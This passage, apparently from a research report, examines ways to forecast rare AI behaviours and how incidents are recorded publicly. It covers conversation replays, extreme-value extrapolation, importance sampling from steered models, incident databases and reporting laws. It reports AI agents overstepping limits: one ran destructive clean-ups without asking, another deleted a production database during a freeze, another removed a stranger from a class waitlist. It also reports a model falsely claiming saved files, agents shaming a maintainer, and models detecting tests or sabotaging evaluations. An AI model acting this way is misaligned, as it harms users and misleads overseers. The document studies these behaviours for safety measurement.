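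A replay uses messages that real users wrote, so it should contain fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario. This matters because recognising tests has already affected models' results in alignment evaluations, as OpenAI notes in a post on situational awareness.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's replays with real conversations and conventional tests on three measures. The last, metagaming, here covers any reasoning about oversight.

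| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99% to 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 62% to 76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

When GPT-5.2 correctly identified a test, it mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved school assignments or users informally trying out the model.

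The 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one test, in which models can sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples in its group, and GPT-5.2 said it was in an alignment test in 43.7% of them. In eight of the other 14 tests in the group, it never said so, although it could identify nearly all of the transcripts as tests when asked.

The replays are close to real use, but not identical. The rates of explicit statements correspond to about 21 cases in 300,000 replays and 54 in a similar number of real conversations, a difference of nearly four standard errors. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations in this experiment, whereas in a forecast the new model continues an older model's conversations, and the older model's style might reveal that they are replays. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7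 times per 100,000 turns when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in live use.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because they read files, run commands and contact other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

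Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.5 taking over the final turn. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator four resources:

- the original transcript, so that a repeated command could return the same result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely;
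- a database of past tool requests and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

A separate GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated version of each final turn and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation could therefore fool GPT-5.4, but a better judge might still notice differences. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

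In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's real internal use, which supports the forecast. However, the two results are not fully independent, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with a near-final version of Sol.

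OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

### Replays for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To test how well outsiders could forecast a model's behaviour, Williams and colleagues had their models write new final replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

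Sheahan and Carroll report that the WildChat replays also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the live rate. An outsider could therefore have found the behaviour using old conversations unrelated to GPT-5.1. The method's errors were about 37 times larger for six categories linked to tool use or long tasks than for the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

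Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it became about three times larger. This is understandable, since a grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily tell whether the model had doubts.

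These results probably overstate what an outsider would achieve. OpenAI ran the WildChat replays with the same safety systems it uses in ChatGPT, which someone with ordinary API access may not be able to reproduce. Outsiders also have no live rates to check their forecasts against.

Researchers can still use WildChat to compare models from different developers, who cannot share private conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from audits with Petri, the tool that UK AISI adapted for its sabotage tests. The two methods rated the same model as better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

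This agreement is surprising, because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat is mostly short, everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also appears in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, common faults such as overconfidence and poorly judged refusals may dominate both scores, in which case Petri's overall score is a weaker measure of rare, serious misbehaviour than it appears. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

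## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 could rule out a new behaviour only if it occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At that scale, a behaviour that appears in one response per million would occur thousands of times daily. By the 3/N rule, a developer would need about three million responses without the behaviour to show that it is rarer than one in a million. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to forecast such behaviours using 100 to 1,000 queries.

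A behaviour can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because it is unlikely whatever the input. Suppose a model leaks a password in one conversation out of 100,000. It may do so whenever a user writes a certain odd phrase, which appears in that share of conversations, or it may have a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so whatever the user writes. Repeating one ordinary query a million times would reveal the random leak but not the effect of the phrase, while a search for trigger phrases would do the reverse.

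### One query's risk and a deployment's risk

To separate these cases, Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the query has only ever produced refusals, so such a query can still provide information about risk.

From the elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of n queries, they define three kinds of risk:

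- worst-query risk, the highest of the n probabilities;
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 1,000 queries each have a 0.001 probability of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 0.001 and no query exceeds a threshold of 0.1, but the aggregate risk (the probability that at least one query elicits the behaviour) is 0.63.

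### Extending a line from ten scores

All three risks depend mostly on the few queries with the highest probabilities, but a small test will not include the most dangerous queries of a large deployment. Jones and colleagues therefore use four steps to extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
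3. Rank the scores. The share of queries that score at least as high as the one ranked i is S = i/m. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. In a deployment of n queries, about one query should belong to the top 1/n. Set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

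The original paper prints the formula in the last step with the wrong sign for b. The correct version is in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an analysis of the method by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026).

Suppose a developer tests the invented model Larch 3.2 on 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.0001, and the eight in between lie exactly on the line through those two. This line has a slope of about −8.0 and an intercept of about −22.4.

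| Number of queries, n | ln(1/n) | Score, ψ | Worst query's p | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.61 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | −6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | −9.21 | −1.64 | 0.0056 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −11.51 | −1.36 | 0.021 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | −13.82 | −1.07 | 0.054 | 99.6% |

The worst-query figures in the first two rows come from the test, and those below are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by 0.29. The last column assumes that the riskiest 1% of queries follow the line and that the rest never fail.

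A test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would show no failures about 199 times in 200. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the model would have a 42% chance of failing at least once, although even the worst query would have only about a 2% chance of causing a failure. The same line puts the behaviour frequency, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above 0.1, at about one in 6.6 million.

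The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest of the ten probabilities were 0.002 instead of 0.001 and the others stayed the same, refitting the line would raise the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries from 0.021 to 0.049.

### When the tail is straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a value x is

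S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

The constants μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. For large x, ε is tiny, so S(x) ≈ ε and ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

The theorem does not determine which of the three types applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Drawing more queries is a little like searching harder for a bad one, so they expected the highest score to rise in a similarly regular way. The analogy is a reason to try the method but does not prove that the method will work.

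Schwarzer and Niekum show that a tail of the Gumbel type is not enough to make a straight-line forecast reliable. The normal distribution is of this type, yet the logarithm of its tail bends downwards, roughly as −x²/2, so a line fitted to the visible part predicts scores that are too high. A heavier tail, such as that of the Pareto distribution, bends the other way, and the forecast is too low. The line is reliable only if the tail is approximately exponential and the test is large enough to reach the straight part.

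They also found that the method tends to overestimate the risk even when the tail is perfectly straight, which is better in a safety test than underestimating it. Chance irregularities in the ten highest scores tend to flatten the fitted line, so that it reaches higher scores. If the true worst of 100,000 queries in the Larch example has a probability of 0.021, their calculation implies that the average forecast score from many tests of 1,000 queries would correspond to a probability of about 0.05.

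A hidden failure can reverse this. Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains an unusual file format, and that Larch fails on those queries 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such file, and the problem would not show in the other scores. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 0.021, but about ten of those queries would each have a 0.9 probability of failure.

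Schwarzer and Niekum studied the tails of real distributions by scoring hundreds of thousands of WildChat conversations on measures including response length, toxicity and the probability of a harmful first word. The tails' shapes varied widely between measures and with the size of the test, so a method that works for one behaviour may fail for another.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first forecast whether Claude models would reveal information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries designed to extract the information. They then used small samples of these queries to forecast the results for larger samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

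Sampling millions of answers would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments the team measured the probability of one specific sentence containing the information. They calculated this by multiplying the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens, which does not require the model to generate any answers. This method ignores every other way of wording the same information. For behaviour frequency, they used only the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it.

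They also studied how system prompts affect a model's choices. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and put 107 multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question offered one harmless option and one in which the model sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere.

The baseline assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution, instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means that forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

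| Behaviour and type of risk | Line through top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Dangerous information, share of queries above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Dangerous information, at least one failure | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned choices, worst query | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, share of prompts above a threshold | 11 | 13,000 |

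The method clearly outperforms the baseline, but an average error of a factor of 50 is large. For the worst query about dangerous information, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some of these errors matter little for safety, because the exact sentences were so unlikely that both the forecast and the true probability were tiny. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

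Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six, and nobody can check such a forecast before release. A slight bend in the tail that was harmless over three orders of magnitude could cause a large error over six, although Jones and colleagues argue that the longer forecast requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

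A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key word. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for forecasts that used the highest probability in the test. But these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the key word without giving useful instructions.

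The main results also lack an outside replication. Schwarzer and Niekum used a different task because Jones and colleagues' experiment was closed-source and repeating it would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. In their task, a small model must keep a password secret. They trained the model to have a more predictable tail, which reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about sixtyfold on passwords it had not seen. Their first attempts often made the model predictable by making it leak more, so they blocked any training signal that would raise the risk. With a larger model, the error fell only by a factor of about 1.4. The method could make forecasts more reliable only for kinds of failure that the developer already knows how to include in training.

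### Reweighting answers from an unsafe model

Extrapolating across queries requires each query's elicitation probability, but confirming a probability as low as 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Importance sampling requires fewer answers because it samples them from a less safe model and corrects for the difference between the two models.

Suppose a model can respond to a query only with a refusal or one of two harmful answers. A researcher makes a second, unsafe version that gives the harmful answers much more often.

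| Answer | Original model | Unsafe model | Weight (original / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.50 | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.30 | 0.000267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

In 100 samples, the unsafe model gives A about 30 times and B about 20 times. The researcher adds up the weights of these answers and divides by the number of samples:

(30 × 0.000267 + 20 × 0.0001) / 100 = 0.0001

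The original model's true rate of harmful answers is so low that a hundred samples would contain none 99% of the time.

The method can also produce an underestimate that looks precise. Suppose the original model gives a third harmful answer, C, with probability 0.0001, but the unsafe model gives it only once in a million samples. C raises the true rate of harmful answers to 0.0002, but 100 samples from the unsafe model will almost never include it, so the estimate will usually stay near 0.0001. The method is reliable only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the original, and researchers may not know all of those ways.

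In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests. They created the unsafe models by activation steering, which compares a model's internal activity on two sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and uses the difference to push the model away from refusing. Answers contain many tokens, so small differences between the unsafe and original models' probabilities at each token can multiply into enormous weights. To limit this, the team could blend the two models' probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens.

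With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. They found a similar benefit for sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The benefit was greatest for the rarest behaviours. However, the comparison is weakest at the lowest probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples yield only about one harmful answer when the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

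The same experiments show how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that produced at least one harmful answer, first when each model always output its most likely next token and then after 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Likeliest answer only | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
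| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from grading errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders make mistakes, and a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests in a sample this large, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3 suggest that the false-positive rate on their answers was well below one in 10,000, but the rate may differ between models.

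### Other ways to reach rare answers

Pernice and Aranguri report that using a less safe model let them estimate rare behaviour with up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They used Qwen 3 4B and a version that others had altered to remove its tendency to refuse. At each step, they mixed the two models' scores for the possible next tokens, in proportions ranging from all altered to all original. For each of 200 harmful prompts, they measured how often several mixtures complied and extended the trend to the original model. For example, if mixtures with 70%, 80% and 90% of the original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the forecast for the original would be 0.01%.

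Pernice and Aranguri's figure of 30 times fewer samples applies to sorting prompts, not to measuring their rates accurately. They took prompts that had drawn no harmful answer in 100 attempts and tested how well the forecasts separated those that would draw at least one in 100,000 attempts from those that would not. A method that made every rate ten times too high would do equally well on this test, because it would still rank the prompts correctly. The reduction in samples is therefore useful for choosing which prompts to examine, but is not directly comparable with Angell and colleagues' figure. The straight trend was observed in one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

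Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to study unlikely events. They start with one completion of a prompt, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. They then keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual results. They repeat this process, varying how strongly the rule favours such results, then combine the samples and correct for the bias, much as in importance sampling. The original model writes all the text, so they do not need a second one.

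*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read or has an extremely high or low probability. According to its lay summary, eight million generations were enough to study completions with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Ordinary sampling would need about twelve million times as many generations to find one such completion on average. The reduction may be much smaller for safety failures. Readability changes gradually, so the search can move towards difficult text in small steps, but a yes-or-no grader does not show whether a refusal is getting closer to a harmful answer.

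*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also avoids using a second model. Its method generates many partial answers and periodically devotes more of the sampling to those that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety tasks. The method still needs a way to recognise which partial answers are likely to lead to the behaviour, which may be difficult if the failure happens only in the last sentence.

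All of these methods estimate how a model responds to a given prompt, so a developer could combine them with Jones and colleagues' line. If the developer drew 500 importance samples for each of 1,000 queries, the first step would take 500,000 answers. Drawing 10,000 ordinary samples for each query would take 10 million.

### What can change after the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This held in their experiments because they drew both from one set of generated queries. But real users bring new kinds of work after a release. If the riskiest queries in the Larch example became ten times as common, 100,000 queries would carry the risk that the table gives for a million. The chance of at least one failure would rise from 42% to 99.6% with no change in the model.

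Users also react to the model's answers, and someone who is refused may ask again. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.02, 50 attempts will succeed at least once 64% of the time. Rewording can have a much larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and found that paraphrasing could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The team picked the highest of 25 estimates, which exaggerates the effect somewhat, and the lower figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling. Still, an estimate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to a whole topic.

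If somebody publishes a wording that triggers the behaviour, an input that appeared once in a million queries may appear thousands of times the next day. The forecast cannot predict this jump, because it treats queries as independent random draws and extends a straight line fitted to past queries.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the highest risk among unseen queries, and the forecasts matched the results well. However, they split the paraphrases at random, with 30% for the test and 70% for the simulated deployment, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both. This made forecasting easier than it would be for requests on new subjects. The deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of the test.

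The method cannot forecast behaviours that depend on abilities a model does not yet have. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so before OpenAI gave its models one, the elicitation probability was zero for every query and there was no tail to extend. The method also cannot forecast a behaviour that nobody has named. Even for a named behaviour, the estimated probabilities can be wrong if the test environment differs from the product. A line fitted to OpenAI's replays would have been affected by the same flaw that made OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking 21 times too low.

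Estimates for one model version may not apply to the next. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to the same share of requests when they always chose the most likely token, but the shares differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. Two versions of a model that look equally safe in a small test can likewise have different tails. Schwarzer and Niekum consider it an open question how the shape of the tail depends on a model's size, data and later training. A developer therefore has to measure the probabilities again for each version. Reusing the same queries makes the versions comparable, but if the developer has trained the new model to refuse those queries, the results will understate the risk from similar ones.

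Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. A developer could estimate elicitation probabilities for incoming queries, track the highest ones, and refit the line as traffic changes. This would reduce the problem of outdated queries and could warn the developer while the worst query still has only a small chance of causing a failure. It would not help with the file format in the Larch example, because the first query involving that format would already have a 90% chance of causing a failure.

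## Public records of incidents outside the laboratory

People without access to company logs cannot sample a model's live traffic. They can test models on old conversations from public datasets such as WildChat, but they rely on user posts, news reports and company disclosures to learn how a model is behaving with users now. These records can show that a behaviour happens, but rarely how common it is or whether it is spreading.

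### Collecting transcripts from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which UK AISI funded. The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for transcripts that users posted between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

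They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which only has to be covert or misaligned. An agent that openly deletes the wrong folder can therefore qualify.

To enter the collection, a post had to mention AI and contain either a word associated with scheming, such as "lie" or "bypass", or an expression of alarm. It also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts and was instructed to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot, and scheming-related behaviour had to be a more plausible explanation than a mundane error. Finally, the researchers removed experiments and merged posts about the same event.

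| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that the first model kept | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The total depends heavily on the cut-off, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7 only 30. The highest-scoring incident, with an 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

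The researchers checked the grader, Opus 4.6, on 52 posts that two people had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Opus's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.70. This suggests that the model applied the scoring rules about as well as a person would, but 52 posts are far too few to measure the false-positive rate, since even a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of several per cent. Only about 0.5% of the posts that Opus read scored 5 or more, so a false-positive rate of 0.25% would mean that about half of them should have scored lower.

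The collection is more useful as evidence that particular behaviours occur. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved files that it had not saved, and repeated the claim when the user asked it to check, much like the invented case of Larch's false saves. In another, Gemini's chain of thought treated a real conversation as a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no sandbagging, a behaviour they consider specific to tests. They also acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions could explain many of the more harmful incidents, such as deleted databases.

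### Fivefold growth and the missing denominator

The study counted 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. To check whether people were simply posting more, the researchers also counted posts that passed the first filter, which rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction, which rose 1.3-fold. In a regression on the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month. With both posting volumes held constant, the published coefficient implies growth of about 27% a month.

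More talk about AI therefore explains only part of the rise. Posts wrongly flagged as incidents are unlikely to explain the rest, because their number should grow roughly in line with the total number of posts. If anything, they would have made the rise in real incidents look slower than it was.

However, both comparisons measure posting, and neither measures use. In the same five months, developers released several models designed for agents, as well as OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents. People who let an agent change their files and send their emails give it more opportunities to do something they did not want. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

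reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents posted

If reports rise fivefold while use triples and the share of incidents that people post doubles, incidents per use change by a factor of 5 / (3 × 2) = 5/6, a fall of one sixth. The table applies the same calculation to the study's 4.9-fold rise. Each entry is the factor by which incidents per use would have changed.

| Growth in use | Share posted unchanged | Share posted up 1.7-fold | Share posted doubled |
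|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 2.88 | 2.45 |
| Twofold | 2.45 | 1.44 | 1.23 |
| Threefold | 1.63 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Fivefold | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The public record does not show which entry is closest to the truth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their method cannot supply the denominator or reliably track changes in a model's propensities. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers using AI for work posted most of the cases recorded this year, so the number of tasks given to coding agents would be a better denominator than the total number of chatbot users.

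The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the observatory's later counts as 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026. If the incidents are independent, the increase from June to July is nearly seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. If the counting method stayed the same, July only matched the level of late winter, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presents it as a record. The original study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. June may also have been unusually quiet, since the first five months of the year averaged 240 incidents a month if the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July.

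Agencies that monitor drug side effects often compare shares of reports instead of totals. Suppose false saves account for 20 of 200 posts about Larch 3.1 and 60 of 300 about Larch 3.2. The share has doubled from 10% to 20%, and calculating it does not require knowing how many people use either version. But the share would also rise if other complaints became rarer, or if a news story prompted people to check whether their files had been saved. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses shares of news coverage to compare 14 themes. A theme's share can fall even as its number of incidents grows.

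### Two databases built around harm

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover a wider range of AI systems than the study of X. They include incidents that caused or could cause harm, whereas the study included misaligned or covert behaviour whether or not it hurt anyone.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Actual harm ("incident") or an event that could plausibly lead to it ("hazard") |
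| Who supplies cases | People submit published sources, and editors decide | Software collects news articles, and language models classify them |
| Model details | Name of the product or model, if known | Language models generate a summary and details such as harm type and country from three articles |
| Duplicates | Editors attach later sources to the existing incident | A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar earlier ones |

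When reviewing an event, editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to leave out model errors with no consequences, routine loss of service and general criticism of a product. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

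Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database captured only a small fraction of the incidents they found. They attribute this to its reliance on news coverage, but the difference in definitions must also contribute, because a false claim about a saved file would not qualify for the database unless the user lost something that mattered.

The OECD's monitor is faster and more automated. A 2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes two OpenAI models that classify events and the articles about them. If most of the articles about an event describe a hazard, the monitor changes the event's label from incident to hazard, so the label can depend on which newspapers covered the story. The page gives a figure of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The OECD changed its method in November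 2024 and has been reclassifying older cases so that figures from before and after the change are comparable.

Neither database's published description lists a field for the model's version or configuration. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. A rise in incidents recorded under "ChatGPT" could therefore involve several models and many system prompts, and the entries would not show when the behaviour began.

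A failure of Replit's AI coding agent shows how much the handling of duplicates matters. In July 2025, the agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system. The study's collection period began three months later, but two of the posts it collected, from October and December, appear to describe this deletion. Two others describe a later case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and a fifth lists failures by several tools.

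The study's software had merged all five posts. At the review stage, the researchers split them into five incidents because the dates were too far apart, although they described two of the posts in their notes as later reports of events already on the list. The study describes this stage as manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. The table shows how the study treated the database deletion and how the other two sets of rules would treat it.

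| Record | Entries for the deletion | Date attached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of X | Two | October and December 2025, when people posted | Posts with images or chat links |
| AI Incident Database | One, with later sources attached | July 2025, when it happened | Any suitable public source |
| OECD monitor | One for the first days of coverage, and possibly more for later articles | July 2025, when the news broke | News articles |

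The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event, according to its documentation. Coverage of a lawsuit or an anniversary could therefore create a second entry for the same failure. The study of X merged many duplicates, including 112 posts about one OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails. But it reviewed only groups of three or more posts, so mistakes in smaller groups may remain.

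### What companies must report

Laws in the EU and California now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the EU AI Act's deadlines as 2 to 15 days. Those deadlines are in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the main rules for such systems until at least December 2027.

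Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | California's SB 53 |
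|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
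| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services or, for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Published | The duty does not require publication of reports | An anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027 |

Under the code, companies should also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They have to identify the model involved and analyse what went wrong, including the relevant inputs and outputs. This is close to a usable record of a behaviour, but it is not public. California likewise exempts individual reports from its public records law.

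SB 53's last trigger is the only one in the table that can apply to a model's behaviour before anyone suffers harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

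Most behaviours that developers track fall far below these triggers. Lying About Tools, calculator hacking and goblin metaphors would not qualify on their own, however common they became. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for an Australian gym class so that its user could have the place. The agent clearly went beyond what its user wanted, but neither law would require a report. Even a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues link to an AI coding tool, would probably not count as irreversible.

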